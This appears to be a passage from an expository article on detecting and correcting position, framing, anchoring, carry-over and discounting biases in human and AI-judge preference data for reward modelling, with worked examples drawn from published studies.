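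In some settings, s probably varies. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) develops a chess model that allows order to matter more between stronger players. If s differs between pairs, showing each pair in both orders is enough, because s cancels within each pair. But if x gains more from coming first than y does, half of that extra gain remains in the estimate. Butler and Whelan describe a model that treats "x first" and "x second" as separate competitors, each with its own strength. This model can fit such data, but the analyst still has to decide which of the two strengths, or what mixture of them, counts as x's utility.

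### Position bias in people

The best-known evidence comes from a study that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977. In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying to influence people's choices with smells. In a similar study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also strongly favored the ones on the right.

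Showing raters identical options measures position bias directly, because the difference in utility is known to be zero. Position bias can also have its largest effect on these pairs, so the four-to-one ratio can't be used to predict how a rater would choose between a good answer and a bad one. The ratio does suggest that asking raters about their habits can't replace varying the order of the options.

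Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, provides evidence from answers that differ in quality. Until August 2009, the sites listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, so the older of two tied answers always came first. They then switched to random order. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), voters were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page. An earlier analysis of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled all the data.

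Position may matter for programmers too. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people who saw two suggested pieces of code, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the top suggestion and Shift+Tab the bottom one. Tab is also the usual key for accepting a single suggestion, so habit could favour the top. Chi and colleagues randomised the order and logged it with a user ID, so an analyst could use the logs to estimate the average advantage of a position. Estimates for individuals would be rough, since the average user cast only seven votes. The median vote took seven seconds, which Chi and colleagues read as a sign that people considered both suggestions.

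*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) was more cautious about the same votes. It kept only those for the second suggestion, because users may accept the first with little comparison. This filter works if the problem is pure inattention, since everyone who chose the second suggestion had compared the two. But it overcorrects if one slot has a constant advantage. In the example with utilities 0.8 apart, the remaining votes would give log-odds of 0.95. The filtered data can't show which problem is present, because every winner is in the second slot.

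### Position bias in AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters. Position bias is easier to study in these models because an experimenter can present the same pair in both orders without the first answer affecting the second. A person who sees the same pair again may remember their earlier choice and repeat it.

The bias varies widely between judges and tasks. In the 27 runs where Żatuchin could check for it, order decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run, while Llama 3.1 70B picked it 92% of the time in another. These runs date from January 2025 and used models that are now old, but newer models show the bias too. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra and 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B.

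*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second response over 60% of the time in pairs with randomised order. The response that people preferred was second almost exactly half the time, but this doesn't show that people are unbiased, because shuffling the pairs after people had judged them would produce the same result however biased they were.

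If a model nearly always picks the same position, its answers cannot be corrected to show which option it prefers. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested whether models favour stereotypes by showing them pairs of sentences in both orders. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B picked the same position almost every time, so it scored 1.00 for stereotype preference in one order and 0.00 in the other. Its average of 0.50 is therefore not evidence that it is neutral. By contrast, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.826 and 0.807, so its preference for the stereotypical sentence was not a product of order.

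Removing position bias doesn't always improve a judge's agreement with people. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied judges that choose a score from a list. They compared averaging over ten balanced orders of the scores with asking ten times in one fixed order. Balancing detectably improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for judges with a strong bias. On one dataset of summaries, the correlation rose by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B, which favoured the first score on the list, but by only 0.018 for the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B.

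These mixed results make sense, because removing a judge's slot advantage recovers the judge's own preferences, which may differ from people's. Cai and colleagues therefore correct for slot advantage and for differences from human preferences separately. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges in both orders, removed each judge's slot advantage, and then used a smaller set of human comparisons to bring the result closer to what people prefer.

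Accuracy can also fall after correction because a model fails to give valid answers in one of the orders. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3.6 27B fell from 84.6% to 81.4% when the analysis averaged over both orders. The model had failed to give a valid answer in the swapped order for 67 pairs that it had judged correctly in the original order.

### Which data are enough

Preference labels alone can't show a position bias if the order of the options wasn't recorded. If the order was logged and varied enough to meet Cai and colleagues' condition, the data are enough to detect, measure and correct a constant advantage for one position. If raters differ, the log must also include their IDs. If the advantage differs between pairs, correcting it requires collecting data with each pair shown in both orders. Outside evidence isn't required, though pairs known to be equally good make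 the bias easier to measure.

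## Can the effect of wording and presentation be measured and removed?

Screen order is one kind of frame, and so are the wording of an answer, the question put to the rater and the page layout, provided they have no bearing on which answer is better. Swapping two answers reverses the advantage of coming first, so an analyst can cancel it. The effect of wording can't be cancelled the same way, because a rater's unframed choice needn't lie halfway between the choices made under "90% survive" and "10% die".

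### Wordings, questions and displays

In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the group. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so the certain option was that 400 people would die. Only 22% of this group chose it.

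The question people are asked can have a similar effect. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a choice between two vacation spots, one of which has both more attractions and more drawbacks. People tend to pick that spot both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. A rater comparing a brilliant but reckless answer with a dull but safe one might likewise pick the brilliant one whether asked which is better or which is worse. Raters are normally asked only which answer is better, and the paper argues that this may leave reward models less sensitive to harmful text.

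Researchers have studied interfaces less. Lambert writes that nobody knows much about how subtle changes in an interface affect its users. Lambert's example is that people may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though they want fast replies. In an experiment with 124 people, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) showed some randomly chosen raters a statistic beside each option. Their choices moved towards that statistic, although nobody had told them to use it. The options were routes on a grid map, which are much simpler than chatbot answers.

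Some changes of wording alter the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If new instructions replace "more helpful" with "more informative", raters may change their choices because they are judging something else. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will look consistent, even if the developers meant something different.

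As with screen order, a dataset collected in a single frame can't show a framing effect. The reliable way to measure one is to assign raters at random to two versions of the same comparison. Comparing two old datasets with different instructions doesn't isolate the effect, because the raters and prompts probably differed too.

### Learning from people who choose against the frame

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what an analyst can learn from such an experiment even if each person makes only one choice. Their method covers two options and two frames, and rests on four assumptions:

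- The frame doesn't change what people prefer. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season matters to the choice.
- The frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- The frame never pushes anyone the wrong way, so nobody chooses A only in the frame that disfavours it.

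Suppose 40% of raters choose answer A over answer B in the frame that disfavours A, and 70% do so in the frame that favours it. Raters who chose A despite the frame would also have chosen it with the frame's help, so 40% of raters choose A in both frames. By the same reasoning, the 30% who chose B in the frame that favours A would choose B in both. Together, these consistent choosers make up 70% of raters, and 40/70 of them, or 57%, prefer A. In general, if A's share is y₀ in the frame that disfavours it and y₁ in the frame that favours it,

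$$\text{share of consistent choosers who prefer A} = \frac{y_0}{y_0+(1-y_1)}.$$

With 100 raters in each frame, the 57% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

The other 30% of raters follow the frame, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer. The share of all raters who prefer A could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of these raters prefers A, to 70%, if all of them do. Averaging the two frames gives 55%, which is lower than the 57% among raters who ignore the frame, because averaging splits the frame-followers evenly between A and B. Goldin and Reck note that this pull towards 50% could change the result of a referendum that needs a super-majority, if officials randomised the wording of the question.

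The frame may push some raters away from the option it favours. They might distrust an answer that sounds too cheerful, for example, and choose A only when the frame disfavours it. The method would misclassify these raters as consistent choosers and count half of them for each option, which also pulls the estimate towards 50%. Among true consistent choosers, at least 57% would then prefer A. But up to 30% of all raters could be such contrarians, leaving only 10% who certainly prefer A, so the range for the share of all raters who prefer A widens to between 10% and 100%.

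Goldin and Reck also treat each person's choice in each frame as fixed, while the Bradley-Terry model treats it as partly random. Suppose all raters have the same utilities and the two frames shift their log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. If A wins 40% of the time in one frame and 70% in the other, it would win 55.5% of the time without a frame, close to the 57% from Goldin and Reck's formula. The two estimates differ more when one frame produces a lopsided result. With win rates of 5% and 60%, Goldin and Reck's formula gives 11% for the consistent choosers, while the Bradley-Terry calculation gives 22% for everyone. Data with only one choice per rater can't show which account is right.

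### Why consistent choosers may not represent the rest

The 57% may not hold for all raters, because those who choose consistently may differ from those who don't. Goldin and Reck compare this to a familiar problem in economics, that people who select themselves into a group often differ from those who don't. Education or experience may affect both what people prefer and how easily a frame sways them. People also tend to resist a frame when they have a lot at stake, so if those who prefer A care more about the choice than those who prefer B, they will be overrepresented among the consistent choosers.

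One remedy is to apply the formula separately to each group of people with the same recorded characteristics and then combine the results. This method assumes that the frame-followers in each group have the same preferences as its consistent choosers. It requires data about the raters, and it fails if the characteristics that matter are missing.

Another remedy is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this a decision quality instrument, and suggest time pressure or having people memorise a ten-digit number. Suppose some raters, chosen at random, get more time, and A's shares among them under the two frames are 45% and 60% instead of 40% and 70%. Consistent choosers now make up 85% of raters instead of 70%. Those who choose A rise by 5 points and those who choose B by 10, so a third of the raters whom the extra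 time made consistent prefer A. This suggests the 57% among the original consistent choosers is too high for raters in general. The calculation is invalid if raters use the extra time to find an error in A, because even those who ignored the frame would then change their choice.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to pension enrolment at a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998, the firm began enrolling new employees unless they opted out. Before then, new employees had to sign up. Participation was 49.1% under the old default and 85.9% under the new one. By the formula, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The firm didn't assign employees to defaults at random, but those hired before and after the switch had similar characteristics.

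The estimate for all employees depends on what one assumes about those who followed the default:

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They like enrolment no more than consistent employees do | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
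| They followed the default when choosing wasn't worth the effort | 69.2% |

The data are evidence against the assumption behind the 77.7% estimate. Groups with more consistent employees also had more employees who preferred to enrol, and both shares rose with pay. The estimates in the last two rows account for this in different ways, and in both a clear majority still prefers enrolment. But if some employees react against the default, the data show only that at least 35.0% prefer enrolment.

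There is some evidence that the method found real preferences. Employees fully owned the employer's contributions only after two years, and groups with a stronger preference for enrolment were much more likely to stay that long. But Goldin and Reck accept that some consistent choosers may be making the same mistake under both defaults. A young employee who gives too little weight to retirement might refuse to enrol either way, and the method would count this as a preference. Similarly, a rater biased towards long answers may choose the longer one under every wording.

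### Reasoning from a theory of the mistake

If the same person chooses in several frames, an analyst can also try to infer that person's true ranking. *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) starts with a theory of how people go wrong, written as a distortion function that maps each possible true ranking to all the rankings a person who holds it might express. The analyst then keeps every true ranking that could have produced all the observed ones, and rejects the theory if there are none.

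In their example, a voter ranks three parties as Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and as Centre, Right, Left on another. The theory assumes the voter makes only small errors, which can swap two parties next to each other in the true ranking. Such errors can't reverse two parties and also leave the third between them. The first ranking puts Left above Right with Centre between them, so the voter must really prefer Left to Right. The second puts Centre above Left with Right between them, so the voter must really prefer Centre to Left. The only possible true ranking is Centre, Left, Right, which the voter never expressed.

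Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule that needs no theory of how people make mistakes. It keeps only the rankings that no frame reverses, so here it ranks Centre above Right and leaves Left unranked. They describe the rule as the most discerning one "that never overrules choice". Goldin and Reck object that most people are observed in only one frame, so an analyst can't tell whose choices are consistent. They also object that the rule provides no information about the preferences of people whose choices depend on the frame.

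The two approaches can contradict each other. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks b above a because b is above a both times. But suppose that any mistake large enough to reverse two options also reverses everything between them. Then the true ranking must be either c, a, b, d or d, a, b, c. For example, a small mistake could turn c, a, b, d into the first observed ranking by swapping a and b, and a large one could turn it into the second by reversing the whole list. Both possible true rankings put a above b. This conclusion depends on the assumed theory of mistakes, and Goldin and Reck warn that rival theories are often hard to tell apart by observing choices.

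A weaker theory may be enough for a rating page that highlights some options. If highlighting can only help an option, an option that wins without being highlighted must be better than the one it beat. Goldin and Reck rely on the same reasoning when they trust people who choose against the frame. The log must record which options were highlighted. The theory must also allow for random errors, because otherwise a single careless judgement could reverse the conclusion. Rubinstein and Salant leave this to future work.

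### Experiments with readers of AI text

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) reports an experiment that fits Goldin and Reck's design well. It asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style, such as Cockney. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. Readers saw correct labels, swapped labels or no labels, at random. They chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 61.5% when it was credited to Queneau, a framing effect of 13.7 percentage points. It's reasonable to treat the label as a frame because who wrote a passage doesn't affect whether it sounds Cockney.

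By Goldin and Reck's formula, 86% of these judgements were consistent, and 55.4% of the consistent ones favoured the AI passage. Readers who saw no labels chose it 55.3% of the time. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since both figures have margins of error of about 3 points. A plain average of the two labelled conditions also gives about 55%. Researchers can make this check because they can leave off a label, but they can't do the same with a survival rate, which has to be described in some way.

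Thirteen AI models that judged the same passages were much more sensitive to the labels. They chose the AI passage 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. By the formula, 45% of their consistent judgements favoured the AI passage, but without labels they chose it 49.4% of the time. If 49.4% is their real preference, about 57% of the judgements that followed the label would have gone to the AI passage without it. The consistent judgements would then be a poor guide to the ones that followed the label, although chance could account for much of the gap.

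Some labels give readers information they can reasonably use. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Readers liked the advertisement best late in the answer when it had no label, but after the end when it was labeled "Sponsored". In the fitted model, the late position beats the end position in 56% of decided comparisons without the label and in 41% with it. The change is large and well measured, but it need not be a bias. Readers may sensibly want to keep paid text out of an answer once they know that someone paid for it, and an analyst who removed the label's effect would remove that objection.

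Other experiments found little or no average effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) gave 254 people a short story labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or with no author named. The labels didn't change average evaluations, although readers thought the "human" stories had taken far longer to write. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more willing to recommend stories with an AI label, so the label may have affected different readers in opposite ways. If such effects cancel out, Goldin and Reck's formula counts everyone as consistent. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice even when the labels were swapped. But 31% of participants failed a check of whether they remembered the task, so the label may have been too easy to overlook.

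A display can also help raters without favouring either answer. *DxHF* (2025) tested a page that splits each answer into separate claims, colours the important ones and links related claims across the two answers. Compared with plain text, it improved accuracy by 6.4% when raters were less certain, and added 18 seconds to the average judgement. In a follow-up test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full display, 65.7% without links and 63% without colours, but with about 108 judgements per version these differences could easily be chance. Such a display could serve as a decision quality instrument in the same way as extra time. However, an AI model picks the claims to emphasise, so the display could introduce a bias of its own.

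### Which data are enough

Preference labels alone can't reveal a framing effect. Logged data can reveal one if the wording or display varied, the log recorded the variation, and the raters and answers were otherwise comparable. Randomly assigning raters to one of two frames is enough to measure the average effect, though opposite effects on different raters can cancel out. If the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, the same data also show the preferences of raters who would choose the same answer under both frames, and put limits on the share of all raters who prefer each answer. Finding the exact share requires a further assumption about raters whose choices change with the frame, or outside evidence about what they prefer. Showing each rater both frames directly identifies those who choose consistently, but seeing one frame may affect how a rater judges the other.

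## Does anchoring leave a trace in comparisons?

In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring by asking people to estimate the length of the Mississippi. The median estimate was 800 miles among people who weren't given a number first. It was 300 miles among people who were first asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those first asked about 2,000 miles.

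This result has been replicated. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 published psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was one of the ten effects that replicated consistently. FORRT's catalogue entry *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* also counts the replication as successful. But people in these experiments gave estimates, while a rater only says which of two answers is better, and much of an anchor's effect can disappear when an estimate is reduced to a choice.

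Researchers use "anchoring" for three situations: the rater sees a number or standard before judging, an earlier item in the session affects the current judgement, or one of the two options serves as the reference for the other.

### A number or standard seen beforehand

Suppose an anchor A pulls every judgement a share λ of the way towards itself. An option with utility u then seems to be worth u + λ(A − u). When a rater compares two options, the difference between them is

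$$[u(x)+\lambda(A-u(x))]-[u(y)+\lambda(A-u(y))]=(1-\lambda)\,[u(x)-u(y)].$$

Anchoring adds the same term, λA, to the value of both options, so it cancels when they are compared. The log-odds of choosing x become β(1 − λ)[u(x) − u(y)], so the better option is still chosen more often, but by a smaller margin. A lower consistency parameter β would produce the same log-odds.

For example, suppose x wins 82% of the time among raters who saw no anchor (log-odds of 1.5) and 74% among raters who saw one (1.05). Since 1.05/1.5 is 0.7, λ is 0.3. This calculation is valid only if raters were randomly assigned to see the anchor, because otherwise the raters who saw it may have been less careful. Reading the anchor might also distract people and so lower β, so the control group should read something equally distracting. Psychologists often compare a high anchor with a low one, but here that design would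 show no difference however large λ was.

An anchor that affects all comparisons equally doesn't change the ranking of answers, but one that affects only some of them makes the scale uneven. For example, a company that shows raters a model answer only for medical questions would underestimate how much medical answers differ in quality.

The anchor also cancels only if it pulls both options equally. A rater may have a firm view of a short answer and a vague impression of a long one, so the pull is 0.1 for the short answer and 0.4 for the long one. With β = 1, raising the anchor by 2 then adds 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing the long answer, and comparing choices made under high and low anchors would reveal this.

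Anchors can also move a belief that raters use to check the answers. Suppose one answer gives the length of the Mississippi as 500 miles and the other as 1,200. A rater who would guess 800 will choose 500 as the closer answer, but will choose 1,200 if an anchor has raised that guess to 1,500. We should therefore expect anchors to distort choices more when raters check facts and figures than when they judge overall quality.

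Earlier judgements don't always act as anchors. Reviewers of scientific papers often revise their scores after reading the authors' reply, and authors complain that the revisions are too small. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, ran a randomised trial that compared revised scores with those of a control group. A score from one group was as likely to be above as below a score from the other, so they found no significant evidence of anchoring.

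### Why ratings drift more than comparisons

Items seen earlier can serve as a standard in the same way. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, showed people circles one at a time and asked them to rate each circle's size on a ten-step scale relative to the whole set. One group saw five small circles and then five large ones, and rated the large ones 8.99 on average. Another group saw the same five large circles twice, and rated them 6.78 on average the second time. Part of this gap is correct, because the ratings were relative to the set and the sets differed. But the second group's average fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second, although the set had not changed.

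In another experiment, the last of five circles was slightly larger than the first but followed three much larger ones. Half of the 50 participants correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of these 25 had given it the lower score. The other 25 misremembered, which wouldn't be a problem for raters who see two answers side by side, since they don't have to rely on memory.

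Wang and Pananjady also propose a correction for ratings. They assume that people score each item by its rank among those seen so far. An item ranked r from the bottom among the first t gets a score of about r/(t + 1), so the first item gets a half whatever its quality. An analyst who knows the order of presentation can recover each of these ranks from its score and build a full ranking by inserting the items one by one.

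People's standards can also drift over a longer session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 people labelled tweets in batches of 50. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order, so we can't tell from the data whether the cause was tiredness, practice or contrast with earlier tweets. If people had compared pairs of tweets instead, any drift that affected both tweets equally would have cancelled out.

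Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested whether comparisons are steadier than ratings by having 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Some experts were much stricter than others, with average ratings between 2.30 and 3.65 on a five-point scale. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from ratings (0.697).

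Strictness can't explain that gap, because marking every painting down leaves an expert's ranking unchanged. A standard that drifts during the session could explain it, but so could effort, since the experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and only 7 on ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. However, the experts always did the ratings first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them.

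### When one option is the reference

Raters can judge an alternative against a reference, such as a draft, a default or the current product's answer. If being the reference adds d to an option's log-odds, d has the same effect as the slot advantage. If x is always the draft, the analyst can't separate d from x's utility without swapping the roles.

An experiment on grammar shows how strong such an effect can be. Linguists often create reference data by having people correct a computer program's analysis of each sentence. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, took 360 sentences and assigned trained annotators at random to correct three drafts of each, one by a person and two by different programs. They then scored both programs against each set of corrected drafts:

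| Origin of the corrected drafts | Accuracy of the Turbo program | Accuracy of the RBG program |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each program looked better when annotators started from its draft, because they left many of its choices unchanged. Using both programs' drafts makes this effect visible. If annotators had started only from Turbo's drafts, Turbo would simply have seemed better.

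Some of the choices that remained after correction were errors. Where the corrected drafts differed, judges who didn't know their origin chose the one that started as a human draft 57% to 64% of the time. That version isn't free of anchoring either, since a human draft can also influence the person who corrects it.

Two options could also serve as references for each other, so that a good answer makes the one beside it look worse. If each option loses a share c of the other's utility, the difference between them becomes (1 + c)[u(x) − u(y)]. This contrast would increase the difference, while an outside anchor reduces it. Only the net effect can be inferred from choices, and it looks the same as a change in β.

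### Carry-over from one choice to the next

A rater who has just picked the first answer three times in a row may feel that the second is due. The answers are new each time, so an analyst who wants to test for this has to describe choices by something that recurs, such as the slot. Let p be the probability that the rater picks the first option, and let y be 1 if the rater picked the first option last time and 0 otherwise. Then

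$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=u(\text{first})-u(\text{second})+s+k\,y,$$

where s is the slot advantage and k is the carry-over. If pairs arrive in random order and raters judge each on its merits, k is zero. A negative k means that raters tend to alternate.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, used a similar test on professionals. In 150,357 decisions by American asylum judges, a judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case, and up to 3.3 points less likely in some subgroups. In an experiment where Indian loan officers reviewed files in random order, the tendency to alternate between approving and rejecting reversed up to 9% of decisions among officers who approved a moderate share of loans and earned a flat fee.

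Chen and colleagues think that most of these people expected good and bad cases to alternate more often than they would by chance. But the researchers can't rule out that a strong case made the next one look weak, because both explanations predict the same decisions.

Lasting differences between raters can look like carry-over. Suppose Ana picks the first slot 70% of the time and Ben 30%, and neither is affected by earlier choices. In their pooled data, first-slot picks make up 58% of the choices that come after a first-slot pick, but only 42% of those that come after a second-slot pick. This happens because a first-slot pick probably came from Ana, and so did the choice after it.

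Analysts can use rater IDs to remove these differences, but the obvious method overcorrects. Suppose an analyst compares each choice with the rater's own average, and a rater picked the first slot in four of eight comparisons. After a first-slot pick, three of the other seven choices are first-slot picks, while after a second-slot pick, four of the other seven are. The rater therefore seems 14 percentage points less likely to pick the first slot after just picking it, even if the picks are in random order. This is a serious problem for data like Copilot Arena's, where the average user cast seven votes. Chen and colleagues avoid it by leaving the current decision out of the average, although that average is imprecise when a rater has made few decisions.

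The order of the pairs must also be random. Consecutive votes in an Arena conversation are about the same exchange, so raters might tend to make similar choices twice in a row even without any carry-over.

Carry-over also occurs among the crowd workers who label data for AI. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, ran the test using expert labels to control for the right answer. In one task, workers judged which of two events happened first. Excluding workers who gave the same answer throughout, the carry-over was −0.511 in log-odds, which lowers a 50% chance of repeating an answer to 37.5%. When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, the effect was positive, so a good translation raised the next one's score.

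Averaging scores from more workers didn't remove the effect, because all the workers saw the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues found that sentences scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one when they used one worker's scores, and 0.12 higher when they averaged 15 workers' scores. They recommend giving each worker a different random order, so that the carry-over becomes noise that averages out.

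### Changes in a rater's state

A whole shift of distressing material might affect a rater for much longer than a single comparison does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to audit preference data for this. Let p₀ be an answer's win rate among unstrained raters, f the share of judgements that raters make under strain, and δ the change in the win rate that strain causes. The overall win rate is then p₀ + fδ, and the difference in reward between the two answers shifts by

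$$\Delta r=\ln\frac{p_0+f\delta}{1-p_0-f\delta}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

If strain affects 20% of judgements and raises an answer's win rate by 15 percentage points in those judgements, the overall win rate rises by 3 points. That adds 0.12 to the reward difference if the win rate was 50%, and 0.39 if it was 90%, because the same change in win rate changes the log-odds more near 0% or 100%.

Shared working conditions make the shift harder to estimate, but they don't make it larger. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their judgements carry only as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Checking the reward model against more labels from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the shift, because those labels contain it too.

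The formula follows from the Bradley-Terry model if strain changes some judgements. The rest is conjecture, because nobody has measured f, δ or the correlation among preference raters. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive posts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support and delay practical advice. Their planned pilot study would look for this style in the answers of three versions of one AI model, so even a positive result wouldn't show that raters' strain caused the style.

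Companies could check in their own logs whether raters choose comforting answers more often after more exposure to distressing material. But a rater who gets more prompts about grief late in a shift may choose comforting answers because those prompts call for them. A better test would randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral material and then give everyone the same comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such experiments, with ethical review because the experiments could harm raters. Even a clear effect might not be a bias, since a distressed rater may know better than a calm one what comforts a distressed user.

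### Which data are enough

Preference labels alone can't reveal any of these effects. To detect and measure the pull of an outside anchor, researchers have to show it to randomly chosen raters and compare their choices with those of raters who saw no anchor. They can also use the second group's choices to correct the ranking, though it needs no correction if the anchor pulls both options equally. Identifying an advantage for a draft or default requires data in which each of the two options takes a turn in that role. Researchers can detect and measure carry-over between choices from logged data if the log identifies raters and the pairs came in random order. Giving each rater a different order keeps carry-over from building up in the totals. Logs can show that preferences change over a shift, but only an experiment can show that strain is the cause.

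## Can short-sightedness be told apart from what a rater values?

Researchers can vary the order of the answers, the wording of the question or an anchor without changing the answers themselves, but myopia is harder to isolate because it concerns the answers' consequences. A rater who prefers code that runs now to code that will be easy to maintain may be short-sighted, or may not care much about maintenance. Researchers can use choices to distinguish these explanations only if the same benefit arrives sooner in some comparisons than in others.

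### Three ways to discount the future

To discount the future is to give a later outcome less weight than the same outcome now. Let D(t) be the weight of an outcome that arrives after t steps, where a step could be a day or a year. There are three common formulas:

- Exponential discounting: D(t) = γᵗ. Each extra step multiplies the weight by the same per-step discount factor, γ.
- Hyperbolic discounting: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and k sets how steep the fall is.
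- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = bγᵗ for every later step. The present-bias factor, b, lowers the weight of everything that isn't immediate. If b = 1, this is exponential discounting.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example of hyperbolic discounting. Someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, this person changes their mind and takes the $100. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, a known result that Skalse and Abate (2025) restate in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

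This is one reason to call b < 1 a bias and γ a matter of taste. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the exponential factor γ as part of a person's preferences and study present bias as a departure from it. In reinforcement learning, γ is often just a setting that developers choose, partly to keep long sums of rewards finite.

### When the delay varies

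Suppose raters choose between receiving an outcome and receiving nothing, and researchers vary only when the outcome arrives. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the log-odds of choosing the outcome are βuD(t).

| Delay | Observed log-odds | Observed win rate | Log-odds if exponential | Log-odds if hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 88% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One step | 1.2 | 77% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
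| Two steps | 1.08 | 75% | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The log-odds for both delayed outcomes include the factor b, so dividing one by the other cancels b and gives γ = 1.08/1.2 = 0.9. The first step of delay gives bγ = 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, so b = 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. β and u also cancel in these ratios, so neither has to be known. The last two columns show what the simpler formulas predict when fitted to the first two rows, and neither prediction matches the third row. A fourth delay would test the quasi-hyperbolic formula, which predicts log-odds of 0.97 after three steps.

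The estimates need a lot of data. With 1,000 labels at each delay, the margin of error is about 0.09 for the product bγ, 0.16 for γ alone and 0.20 for b alone. Response times might help. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) estimated discount factors for 100 decision-makers with and without response times. Adding response times raised the estimate for almost 90% of the decision-makers, which suggests that choices alone made them look slightly too impatient.

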